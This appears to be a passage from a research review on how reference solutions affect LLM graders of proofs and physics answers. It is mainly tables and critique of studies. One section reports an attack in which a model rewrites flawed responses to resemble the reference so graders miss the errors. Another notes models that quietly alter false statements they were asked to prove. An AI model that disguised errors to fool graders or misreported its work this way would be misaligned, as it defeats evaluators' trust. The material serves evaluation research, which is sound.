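The table gives the mean absolute error in points. The first row shows the errors a grader would make by giving every proof the average human score.

| Method | *MathArena* | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched solution and plain scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
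| Matched solution and difficulty-weighted scheme | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Matched solution and milestone scheme | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Matched solution and hybrid scheme | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Without a reference, the grader had a larger error than one that ignored the proofs. It could recognise complete proofs but almost never gave a score below 3, so it scored weak proofs far too high.

On the *MathArena* proofs, the matched solution reduced the error by only 0.05. Adding a plain scheme reduced it by another 0.78, and using milestones instead reduced it by a further 0.23. On the Shortlist, the corresponding reductions were 0.18, 0.32 and 0.06. The matched solution helped more with ranking, raising Spearman's correlation with the human scores from 0.63 to 0.72 on *MathArena* and from 0.60 to 0.71 on the Shortlist. R1 showed the same pattern in ProofBench.

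These results strengthen the case for marking schemes in one respect, because the model's schemes brought its scores on the *MathArena* proofs much closer to the human judges'. The model wrote its schemes from forum solutions, while the judges used different ones written by experts. In ProofBench, the grader and the judges used the same schemes.

But the gain may not have come entirely from the schemes. The version without a scheme used a short grading prompt with the matched solution added. The versions with a scheme used a much longer prompt, which also required the grader to outline the response's argument and trace how each error affected later steps. Running the long prompt without a scheme would separate the two effects. Mahdavi and colleagues did rule out extra computation alone as the explanation, since repeating the one-call grader and averaging its scores brought no consistent improvement.

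The Shortlist errors also come partly from the conversion. The lowest human grade covers proofs that deserve 0 or 1 on the olympiad scale but is always converted to 1, so a grader that correctly gives a proof 0 is counted as one point off.

### Responses that match no known solution

Grouping solutions helps most when somebody has already posted the method that a response uses. The grader can then compare the response with a solution that uses the same method, and the points correspond to steps that the response needs. Forums may supply many approaches to famous olympiad problems, but most benchmarks store only one solution per problem, and a model may find a method that nobody has posted.

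In the matching step, the model has to choose one of the existing groups, even if none fits. It is instructed to prefer the group that shares the most ideas with the response, starting from the beginning. For example, a response might use ideas A, B, C and D. One group starts with A and then uses different ideas, while another replaces A with E but continues with B, C and D. Read literally, the rule selects the first group because it shares the opening idea, even though the second shares three of the four ideas.

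The grading rules allow alternatives to the matched solution but set stricter conditions for them. An alternative idea must bring the solver equally close to solving the problem, and the response must justify it completely. A correct idea with an incomplete justification earns nothing, whereas a response that follows the matched solution can get partial credit for an equally incomplete step. So a complete proof by a new method may score 7, but a half-finished one will tend to score less than a half-finished conventional proof of the same quality.

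Milestones should reduce this penalty, since they reward results rather than techniques. In the USAMO problem, a milestone could be showing that Q has two neighbouring zero coefficients. A response that proved this without the counting argument would then earn the same points. But some valid proofs may not include that result. The induction on the sum of odd numbers never shows that the 25 pairs each add up to 100, so it would earn no points for a milestone based on that fact.

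Fairness to alternative methods may not explain the milestone schemes' lower error. Difficulty-weighted schemes are still based on the steps of one solution, yet they did almost as well on *MathArena* and equally well on the Shortlist. The most direct test would be separate scores for responses that matched no group well, but Mahdavi and colleagues don't report them.

### Contradictions with the reference

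In the last step, the grader lists the main facts in the matched reference solution and marks as an error any statement in the response that contradicts them. If the reference solution is right, any statement that contradicts it must be wrong, so the grader can find a mistake without working out the mathematics for itself.

The rule fails if the reference is wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues describe their references as correct, and in the grading prompt they call the matched solution guaranteed correct. But their prompt for grouping forum posts keeps any serious attempt at a solution, even one that may be incorrect, and selects each group's representative mainly for being short but coherent. The published prompts include no check of the representative's argument, and a short post is more likely to skip the step where an error would show.

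Graders can also see contradictions that don't exist. Problem 1 of the same USA olympiad asks for a proof that some number N exists beyond which a property always holds. The reference solution that Ospanov and colleagues print uses N = 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), where k and d are given in the problem. A response that uses twice this number is equally correct, because whatever holds beyond N also holds beyond 2N. But a grader told to look for different values of the same quantity might mark the difference as an error.

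Proofs by contradiction cause similar trouble. The reference solution to Problem 2 starts by assuming that all the roots of P are real, which is the opposite of the claim being proved. A grader who mistook this assumption for a fact would find that a correct direct proof contradicts it.

It would be safer to treat a contradiction as a reason to check both texts. The grader would have to identify which statement is false and explain why before deducting points. In the Leipzig collection, such disagreements led authors to correct their own answers. Under the stricter rule, a grader would have marked the model's correct answers as errors.

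### Work done once per problem

The five steps take five model calls for the first response to a problem. Grouping the solutions, analysing them and allotting the points don't depend on the response, so a team can store the results and run only the matching and final grading for later responses.

Suppose a problem has three groups of solutions and 100 responses. Grouping the solutions takes one call, and analysing the three groups and writing their schemes takes six. Matching and grading the responses takes 200, for a total of 207 calls instead of 500. This is still about twice as many as a one-call grader uses. With one response per problem, as in the Shortlist test, storing the results saves no calls.

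Expert review of the schemes is worthwhile for the same reason. Correcting a faulty scheme before grading begins makes the score of every response to that problem more accurate. Experts in Ma and colleagues' study found fault with roughly one in seven generated schemes.

All of this requires a reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues say that writing a good marking scheme without one is an open problem, and that new theorems usually have no existing solution. They suggest that a grader could first sketch the proof it expects and then judge the response against that sketch.

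*MathArena* has since moved to research-level problems, and its organisers now avoid needing marking schemes tied to particular solutions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which models try to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. A response gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for quietly changing the statement, 2 for admitting the change or failing to find a proof, and 3 for saying that the statement is false. The same scale works for every problem because any claimed proof is known in advance to be wrong. On 100 sampled responses, the grader agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time.

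## Tests with false solutions and with responses made to resemble the reference

A grader with a reference solution may give a correct response full marks because it checked the reasoning, or only because the response agrees with the reference. Both methods usually produce the same score. Researchers can tell them apart by giving the grader a false reference, or by rewriting a flawed response to look like a correct one.

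### One set of responses marked three ways

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models mark responses to 1,151 physics questions. (Yeadon also led the separate study of step labels described earlier.) The questions included 720 from British school examinations and 431 from university textbooks, and most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written the responses for an older study. Three people at Durham University marked each response, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

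Each model marked every response under three conditions:

- **Blind:** the grader saw only the question, the response and the number of marks available.
- **Correct solution:** it also saw the reference solution.
- **False solution:** it saw a corrupted version of the reference solution, with the same instructions as before.

DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by applying one of five mechanical changes to the original answer: introducing a factor-of-ten error, flipping a sign, replacing zero with another value, swapping the multiple-choice option or doubling the main number. For example, one reference answer gives 9.4 yards as the difference in length between a 100-metre football field and a 100-yard one, so a tenfold error would make it 94.

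The table gives each grader's mean absolute error as a fraction of the available marks, with its rank agreement (Spearman's correlation) in brackets. The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

| Grader | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 (0.803) | 0.083 (0.863) | 0.381 (0.640) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 (0.820) | 0.065 (0.885) | 0.249 (0.719) |
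| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 (0.845) | 0.070 (0.873) | 0.216 (0.744) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 (0.724) | 0.112 (0.817) | 0.369 (0.589) |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 (0.821) | 0.101 (0.828) | 0.384 (0.619) |
| Committee | 0.127 (0.849) | 0.083 (0.885) | 0.316 (0.772) |

The correct solution reduced every model's error. The false one at least doubled it compared with blind marking, except for DeepSeek, whose error nearly doubled. With a false solution, the committee's error was 0.316, only slightly below the five models' average of 0.320, because the models tended to make the same mistake in the same direction.

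With false solutions, many of the committee's errors fell between 0.8 and 1.0 of the available marks, which Yeadon and colleagues attribute to correct responses that received almost no credit. These errors arose mainly because a one-mark question leaves little to judge besides the final result. A grader that relies on a false reference awards nothing to a response with a different result, however sound the physics. On five questions worth more than one mark, including derivations and multi-step calculations, all five models also gave zero to a response that human markers had given full marks.

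Rank agreement fell much less, even though so many correct responses lost their marks. Suppose six of ten responses to one-mark questions are correct, and a grader with false solutions rejects three of them along with the four wrong ones. Its error is 0.3, but no wrong response ranks above a correct one. The ranking is worse only because the three rejected correct responses tie with the four wrong ones at zero. A committee breaks some of these ties, since a correct response that only two of its five models accept still gets 0.4 marks. This may be why the committee's rank agreement stayed above every individual model's.

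### Where the correct solution helped

The human markers gave full marks to 652 responses. On these, the committee's error was 0.079 when marking blind and 0.084 with the correct solution, so the solution did not help. A grader can err on a full-mark response only by being too harsh, so the committee wrongly withheld about 8% of the marks in both conditions. With false solutions, the individual models withheld between about 29% and 60%.

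The benefit of the correct solution must therefore have come from the other 499 responses. The published averages imply that the committee's error on these fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. One of the textbook questions asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer, 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, includes the pressure of the air above the water. GPT-3.5 left out the air and got about 4.2 × 10⁶. All five models gave this full marks when they marked without the correct solution, apparently because the figure looked reasonable and had the right units. Every model gave full marks and the human markers gave none in 13 such cases, which fell to two when the models had the correct solution.

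Cases of the opposite kind, in which every model gave zero to a response that the human markers had passed in full, rose from nine to 12. In the football field question, the models rejected GPT-3.5's calculated difference of 9.361 yards, although it rounds to the reference answer. Some questions asked only for a rough estimate, such as how many books a library could hold, and the models struggled to accept any figure but their own or the reference's. A reference solution gives one acceptable answer but doesn't specify how far another may differ from it. The solutions clearly didn't eliminate these rejections, though the rise is too small to establish that they caused more.

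### How many false solutions cancel the benefit

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many references can be wrong before graders would do better without them. Let b be the error when marking blind, s the error with a correct solution and f the error with a false one. If a fraction q of the references is false, the average error with references is (1 − q)s + qf. This equals b when

q = (b − s)/(f − s).

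For the committee, the break-even point is q = (0.127 − 0.083)/(0.316 − 0.083), or about 19%. It is about 30% for Claude but only 4% for Grok, which gained little from correct solutions and lost a lot from false ones.

Some of the benchmark audits described earlier found faults in more than 19% of questions, but the estimate doesn't apply directly to those benchmarks. Blind graders do much worse on olympiad proofs than on school physics, so a correct reference helps more with the proofs. Many real errors also differ from the artificial ones because they involve an ambiguous question or a missing assumption, which leaves the reference answer defensible.

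The instructions probably also made graders defer more to the solution. Graders with a solution had to mark the response by comparing it with the solution and be strict about what earned credit, while blind graders had to assess scientific correctness. The wording may therefore explain part of the difference between blind marking and marking with a false solution. Graders got the same wording with correct and false solutions, so it can't explain the difference between those two conditions.

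The instructions with a solution also asked graders to credit a correct alternative method. This offered little protection because the corruption changed the solutions' results, not their methods. A response whose final number contradicts the reference doesn't look like a different method of reaching the same answer. The experiment therefore shows that graders often trust a reference over a correct result, but not how they treat a valid alternative method when the reference is right.

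### Flawed responses disguised as the reference

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind OpenProblemBench) kept the references correct and altered the responses. Its test collection, ComplexEval, covers several kinds of writing and reasoning. The mathematics part uses olympiad problems from ProcessBench, with the official solutions as references.

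They define two biases that a reference solution might cause. In format bias, the grader favours a response that shares superficial features with the reference, such as structure or key words, over a better one. In solution fixation, the grader relies so heavily on the reference that it penalises valid solutions that differ from it.

To test for these, another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote responses that contained an error. It worked in two stages:

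1. **Describe the reference.** For format bias, the description covered the order of the argument, the notation, the pace and the manner of justifying steps. For solution fixation, it covered the theorems used, the type of proof (induction or contradiction, for example) and the main transformations.
2. **Rewrite the response.** R1 restated the flawed steps to fit that description. Its instructions were to keep every error and to leave it in the same step.

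An attack succeeds if the grader finds the error in the original response but misses it in the rewritten one. The table gives success rates for format attacks in mathematics, with a baseline for unaltered responses.

| Grader | Unaltered | Format attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 11% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 32% |

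Attacks aimed at solution fixation succeeded 47% of the time against QwQ-32B and 36% against DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. The format attacks in mathematics support this only weakly. They raised the rate by 24 percentage points for R1 and by 16 for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, but they raised it by far the most for GPT-4o-mini, which is also an ordinary model.

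The solution-fixation attack doesn't match the definition of solution fixation, which concerns valid solutions that differ from the reference. The attack made invalid responses resemble the reference more. A successful attack therefore shows that resemblance can hide an error, but not that graders penalise alternative methods. A grader could have the first weakness without the second, for instance if it checks less carefully only when a response contains familiar theorems.

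Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because rewriting can hide an error from a grader that has never seen the reference. Another part of ComplexEval, with 1,056 pairs of responses across 12 kinds of task, gives an idea of how much this matters. The grader must identify the better response in each pair, after an attacking model has altered the worse one to resemble a reference answer written by DeepSeek-V3.

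On the original pairs, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy as a grader was 69.2% without the reference and 74.0% with it. On the altered pairs, it was 59.7% without the reference and 58.1% with it. The alterations lowered accuracy by about ten points when the grader couldn't see the reference and about 16 when it could, so most of the loss came from the rewriting itself. For all six graders in this part, seeing the reference raised accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it slightly or moderately on the altered ones.

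The attacker, R1, might also have changed more than it was supposed to. If it repaired the faulty step while rewriting it, or introduced an earlier mistake, a correct judgment of the new text would no longer match the original label, and the scoring rule would count the attack as successful.

### Graders that ignored the reference

Graders do not always defer to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that many graders reject a false answer to a short factual question even when it matches a false reference.

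They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, chosen either at random or to be plausible. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original answer was Gianluigi Buffon. The random replacement was Joyce John II, who had nothing to do with football, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They then wrote one response that named the original person and one that named the replacement, and had 13 models judge both against each reference. They instructed the models to judge only whether a response agreed with the reference, so a response naming Joyce John II counted as correct whenever he was the reference answer.

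The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which the graders departed furthest from the references.

| Grader | Original reference | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

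The first column shows accuracy with the original references in the random-swap test; the corresponding figures in the plausible-swap test differed by up to about seven points. A grader that rejected every response would score 50%, since one of the two responses always matches the reference. GPT-4o scored close to that after a random swap, and the graders did worst on responses that matched the swapped reference. Llama scored lower, at 36.2%, so it must also have accepted some responses that contradicted the swapped reference but agreed with the original answer.

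Lee and colleagues attribute this to the graders' own knowledge, and several other results support this explanation. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement was the answer the grader itself would have given, so the graders could follow the procedure. Graders ignored references more often when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They also ignored them more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

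The team's figures show large differences between models, although the team describes the weakness as universal. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, while GPT-4o lost between 27 and 49 after random swaps. Size alone didn't help, and in some families the larger model ignored references more.

### How deference and disregard can both hold

The physics study counts following a false reference as a failure, while the question-answering study counts it as a success. GPT-5 did best in the question-answering study, which makes it one of the most deferential graders there if graders are meant to check answers independently. Its successor, GPT-5.2, was also one of the three models that false solutions misled most in the physics study. The two results are compatible if graders follow a reference unless they are already confident in their own answer.

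The tasks differ in this respect, because a model can recall a goalkeeper's name at once but has to calculate the force on a pool floor. Graders in the physics study returned only a mark, without writing out any reasoning first, so many probably had no result of their own to compare with the reference. The false solutions also looked ordinary, since a number ten times too large still has the right form and units, whereas Joyce John II is an absurd answer to a question about goalkeepers.

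Asking graders to reason in writing before marking made them rely less on false physics solutions and on randomly swapped SciQ references, which fits this account. DeepSeek-V3.2's error with the false physics solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, presumably because it sometimes worked out the correct result. On SciQ, GPT-4o ignored the randomly swapped references even more often, and its loss of accuracy grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. After plausible swaps, however, written reasoning made GPT-4o follow the reference more closely, and its loss shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

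Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. When given false physics solutions, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 0.391, slightly higher than the ordinary model's 0.369, although it did much better when marking blind. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B likewise followed swapped references far more often than the ordinary version. Such models may use their reasoning to carry out the instructions, which in both studies were to compare the response with the reference. This explanation is tentative because no study has yet given the same model both tasks with the same prompt.

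Graders can also defer to the problem statement. In one case from *QEDBENCH*, a problem asked for a proof that a network has a unique minimum-weight set of connections exactly when two properties hold. A response pointed out that one of the properties was unnecessary and gave a valid counterexample. The automated grader judged the mathematics correct but deducted marks because the problem asked for a proof of the original claim. In another case, the claim was false. Human graders gave zero to a response that purported to prove it, but the automated graders accepted the made-up argument.

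### Correct responses that differ from the reference

None of these experiments pairs a correct reference with a correct response that uses another method. The closest test comes from programming, where different changes to a program can fix the same fault. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a grader that reads submitted code and can also run it. It assessed 8,678 pieces of work twice, once with the official fix as a reference and once without.

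The tasks were separate exercises in 5,771 of these trials. When the task was to write a fix, giving the grader the official fix reduced the share of faulty submissions it accepted from 14.3% to 8.7%. The share of working submissions it rejected barely changed, at 0.3% with the official fix and 0.2% without it.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited by how the team decided which submissions worked. They used the benchmark's own test scripts, which the same study shows sometimes reject valid alternatives. For example, the official fix for a permissions fault in the database program Valkey changed a table of commands. One submission instead checked the command being executed, which had the same effect. The script gave it zero, but the grader, which had seen the official fix, gave it full marks. If the grader had also rejected it, the comparison would have counted that mistake as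 a correct rejection.

Guan and colleagues' second argument that the reference doesn't disadvantage correct work is that submissions the grader scored above 75% with the official fix scored about two points lower on average without it. But a valid alternative that lost marks because of the reference would be among the lower-scoring submissions. The grader scored those higher without the fix, by almost 14 points in one group. Most of that increase may have been undeserved, but the averages can't rule out that some of these submissions were valid alternatives.

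Evidence of a penalty is clearer for factual answers that a reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 26 answers that human annotators found correct but reference-based labels marked wrong. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders with facts retrieved from other sources gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a sample of 624 answers, reference-based grading wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. These are alternative answers, though, not alternative derivations of the same answer.

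In mathematics and physics, the evidence is indirect. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) cites at least two earlier studies in which reference answers made automated grading worse, especially on problems with several steps. The suggested reason was that graders became less willing to accept the same idea expressed differently. *SLMJury* (2026) found that small models occasionally reject correct competition solutions with unusual notation or derivations, which graders could do with or without a reference.

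Results on ProofBench suggest that any penalty doesn't apply to all proofs. As described earlier, o3 gave strong proofs higher scores when it had the reference solution and marking scheme. Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs whose scores changed most, by at least four points each, between grading with and without this material. In 80% of them, polished presentation hid a fundamental error. Large changes were therefore usually justified, but neither result separates proofs that follow the reference from proofs that don't.

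To measure how much a reference solution penalizes correct responses that use another method, a team would have to grade both those responses and correct responses that use the reference's method, with and without the reference. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference finds the sum of the first 50 odd numbers by pairing the terms. Correct pairing proofs average 6.5 points without the reference and 6.6 with it, while correct induction proofs average 6.4 without it and 5.6 with it. The reference raises the pairing average by 0.1 points and lowers the induction average by 0.8, so the penalty on induction is the difference between these changes, 0.9 points. Comparing only the scores given with the reference would put the penalty at 1.0, because it would include the 0.1-point gap that exists without the reference.

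### Which remedies worked

Telling a grader to be careful has had mixed results. In one example from Li and colleagues, a grader compared a piece of role-play with the reference point by point even though its instructions warned that the reference might contain errors. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested a related influence by showing graders a low score that a text had supposedly received before. Seven of eight models then gave lower scores. In the one model and task used to test remedies, neither written reasoning nor a warning to disregard the old score reduced the effect. A warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification task.

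Written reasoning helped more in the physics study, where it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's error in all three conditions. But with false solutions the error was still 0.253, more than twice the model's error of 0.108 when it reasoned without any solution.

Independent evidence has worked better. Retrieved facts roughly doubled the scores of the 26 correct answers that the references had missed. In the programming study, the part of the score that came from running the code was almost the same with and without the official fix, and nearly all of the difference came from the part based only on reading the code. Numerical checks can provide similar evidence in mathematics and physics when a problem has a final answer. Proofs can rarely be checked this way unless someone translates them into a formal language. The alternatives for proofs are the flexible instructions and multiple reference solutions discussed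 earlier, but nobody has tested these on false references.

Blind marks are another source of independent evidence, and they require only an extra run of the grader. Yeadon and colleagues ranked the physics responses by how much the five models' blind marks differed. The 20% of responses with the widest spread accounted for 59% of the committee's total error. Sending these to a human marker would leave the rest with an average error of 0.065, compared with 0.127 for all the responses.

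This would not catch the 13 wrong answers that all five models accepted. It also would not detect a false reference, because the models never see the reference when marking blind. To detect one, the models could mark the same responses again with the reference, and one could look for questions on which marks fall sharply. If several models pass a response when marking blind but fail it with the reference, either they missed an error or the reference contains one, and an expert should check both the response and the reference.

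## Whether agreement with experts is an independent check

Most of the studies so far measure a grader's accuracy by how closely its scores match experts' scores. But the experts had often read the same reference solution or marking scheme as the grader. The experts in ProofBench had both, and the human markers in the Durham physics study had the reference answers. If a reference leads experts and graders into the same mistakes, those mistakes count as agreement.

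### Six shared mistakes

Suppose 100 proofs are all correct, and ten use an alternative method. Experts who follow a marking scheme pass the 90 conventional proofs but wrongly mark down six of the ten alternative ones. A grader with the same scheme makes the same six mistakes, so it agrees with the experts on every proof. A grader that hasn't seen the scheme and passes all 100 proofs appears to make six mistakes when its marks are compared with the experts'.

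Another blind grader might wrongly reject six of the conventional proofs. It would be just as accurate as the grader with the scheme, but it would disagree with the experts on the six proofs it rejected and the six they rejected, 12 in total.

| Grader | Proofs judged correctly | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same scheme as the experts | 94% | 100% |
| Blind, no mistakes | 100% | 94% |
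| Blind, six mistakes on conventional proofs | 94% | 88% |

A study that compared the first two graders would conclude that the scheme raised accuracy by six points, when the scheme actually lowered it by six. Separate figures for alternative methods would show a warning sign, because the flawless blind grader agrees with the experts on all 90 conventional proofs but on only four of the other ten. In a real study some proofs are flawed, and a scheme also helps graders find the flaws, so a rise in agreement can partly reflect a real gain in accuracy.

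A second expert doesn't solve the problem if both experts have the same reference. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges, all former olympiad contestants or national finalists, label 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the official solution whenever one was available. Two judges labelled about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

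(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%.

Dekoninck and colleagues state that they assume independence, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the official solution misleads both judges on 6% of the proofs and they err independently on the rest, the same 90.4% agreement would imply an error rate of about 11% for each judge. This is because a mistake that both judges make doesn't lower their agreement. Nobody knows whether the true share of such mistakes is 6% or close to zero.

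### Changing the marking scheme in ProofBench

Ma and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the shared marking scheme. They kept the experts' scores and gave o3 the same reference solutions, but replaced the experts' marking schemes with two new sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one with the original prompt, and o3 wrote the other.

| Scheme given to o3 | Mean absolute error | Within one point of experts | Kendall's tau | Signed error |
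|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' scheme | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.502 | −0.01 |
| New scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | 70.0% | 0.515 | +0.22 |
| New scheme by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% | 0.460 | +0.02 |

The error rose by 20% with one new set of schemes and 24% with the other. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since the errors of five runs with the original schemes had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The experts' schemes had reduced o3's error by 0.37, from 1.33 with the solution alone, while the new schemes reduced it by only 0.17 and 0.13. Roughly half to two-thirds of the benefit therefore disappeared when o3 and the experts no longer shared a scheme.

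Although the experts used their scheme flexibly, having the same scheme seems to have helped o3 match their point values. With Gemini's new schemes, o3 ranked the proofs about as well as before, but its scores moved away from the experts'.

The original schemes may also have been better than the new ones. Ma and colleagues say that Gemini wrote the originals, but call them "human" in their appendix. If experts corrected the originals before using them, the new schemes would be worse, and some of the extra error would come from that difference in quality. If nobody edited the originals, the two sets should be about equally good, because they came from the same model and prompt.

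The test also provides little evidence about how the schemes treat alternative methods. The models wrote all three sets of schemes from the same reference solutions, so a proof that used a different method could lose points under any of them. Testing for this bias would require a scheme based on a different solution and experts who had scored the proofs without seeing either solution.

The experts could also consult an AI-written judgement of each proof, which could have raised agreement. If the model that wrote it made the same kinds of mistakes as the graders under test, experts who relied on the judgement would have repeated some of those mistakes.

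### The responses that ProcessBench discarded

Annotators for ProcessBench sometimes found no error in a response whose final answer contradicted the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded these responses, most of which came from the olympiad-level collections. The discarded responses made up less than 1%, which would be at most about 50 of the roughly 4,900 the team had labelled.

Such a conflict has at least three possible causes:

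- the annotators missed an error;
- the reference answer is wrong;
- the language model that compared the final answers failed to see that two expressions were equal.

The concentration in olympiad problems doesn't help distinguish the first two causes, because harder problems make both more likely. An expert would have had to re-solve each problem to determine which cause applied, and discarding the responses took much less work.

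The rule guarantees that every response labelled "all correct" in the published dataset ends in the recorded answer, so this match is no evidence that either the labels or the answers are right. The dataset also contains no response that experts accepted despite a final answer that differed from the recorded one, so it can't test whether a grader would recognise such a response.

The low rate isn't strong evidence that the reference answers are accurate either. The annotators could see the reference answer, so they knew when a response had reached a different result and had reason to keep looking for a mistake. If the reference answer was wrong, an annotator might have marked a step as an error when it was only terse or unusual. The response would then have stayed in the dataset with a false error label, because the rule removed only responses in which the annotators found no error.

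### Human markers with and without a reference

Fomicheva and Specia (2016) directly tested whether a reference changes human judgement of translations. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, they had 25 people score the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations on a five-point scale. Twenty people compared each machine translation with a professional one. They were split into four groups of five, each with a different set of professional translations. The other five people knew Chinese and compared each machine translation with the original sentence.

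Agreement was low throughout, but slightly higher between judges with the same reference (Cohen's kappa of 0.197) than between judges with different ones (0.163). The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the judges. They had chosen sentences whose machine translations varied most in their similarity to the four references, which would make any bias easier to see.

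In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017), Ma, Graham and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ProofBench, found statistical mistakes in this analysis. With corrected margins of error, the difference in agreement was no longer significant. The average scores were also weak evidence, because two people with the same reference could differ by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76-point difference between the groups.

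The same team then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing any reference. Crowd workers scored each machine translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. The corrected version keeps every acceptable choice the machine made, so a good but unusual translation should score well against it. If the ordinary reference biased workers against unusual translations, a translation like this would score much lower against the ordinary reference.

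This rarely happened. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89 for 100 translations into English and 0.85 for 70 into Spanish. Only two of the 170 translations had unexpectedly low scores against the ordinary reference. In one case the reference was wrong. In the other, the machine had translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* and the reference had *un hombre sincero*. Both were accurate but meant different things. A wrong reference and a valid alternative are the two situations in which deference would do harm, but they were too rare to affect the overall result.

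It isn't clear whether experts judging proofs would defer to a reference more or less than people did in these translation experiments. Most of those people never saw the original sentence, so the reference was their only evidence of what it meant. A mathematician can check a proof without a reference, which should make deference less likely. But checking a hard proof takes far more work than comparing two sentences, so an expert may be more tempted to rely on the reference. Correct proofs of the same result can also differ more than correct translations of the same sentence, because they may have only the conclusion in common.

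A medical education experiment offers some evidence about leniency. In *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs)*, Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 23 medical educators to set pass marks with or without the correct answers and their justifications. Each educator estimated how many barely competent new doctors would answer each of 50 questions correctly. For short-answer questions, the median pass mark was 50% among educators who saw the answers and 64% among those who didn't. For multiple-choice versions of the same questions, both medians were about 61%.

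Seeing the answers seems to have made the educators more aware of how hard the written version was. But the result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.014 against 0.0125), and the educators weren't marking anyone's work. They also received the answers and explanations together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A similar effect on proofs would make experts who had read the solution more generous towards partial progress.

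Studies of school examiners usually give everyone a marking scheme and vary something else. In *What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2010), some examiners also received marked examples of candidates' work, with feedback, but neither the examples nor discussion among examiners made marking more reliable. *Tools for the trade*, related research by two English exam boards, found that English examiners marked more harshly when the examples came from the middle of a mark band rather than the bottom. A reference can therefore change how strictly people mark without making them more consistent.

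There is even less evidence about unusual responses. In *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*, Child, Munro and Benton (2015) cite research showing that examiners tend to be less reliable on questions where they have to scrutinise unexpected answers. This suggests that examiners disagree more about alternative methods, but not that they mark them too low. In their own experiment, 20 examiners marked 150 English scripts using one of two layouts of the same mark scheme. Agreement improved on one question and did not clearly change on the other.

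### The case for shared criteria

One could reply that experts must share criteria, because otherwise their scores would vary too much to be useful. In their review of research on exam marking, Meadows and Billington describe studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave widely different marks to the same English script, and then to the same mathematics script. Training can reduce such differences. In *Impact of a Structured Faculty Development Program on Reducing Examiner Variability* (2026), a measure of agreement on short medical essays rose from 0.79 to 0.91 after examiners took a structured course.

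The reply is right about partial credit. Two mathematicians may agree that a proof covers only the easy half of a problem and still disagree on whether it deserves one point or three. Mathematics doesn't settle this, so they need a convention. A grader can't be expected to guess that convention, so it is fair to give the grader and the experts the same marking scheme.

Unlike partial credit, a proof's validity doesn't depend on the marking scheme. A benchmark could therefore report two results: agreement on validity with experts who hadn't seen the reference, and agreement on partial scores with experts who had used the scheme. ProofBench already has suitable categories. When two of its experts differed by more than a point, they first had to agree whether the proof was incorrect (0), partial (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7). A valid proof by an alternative method should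 be in the top category, whatever the scheme contains.

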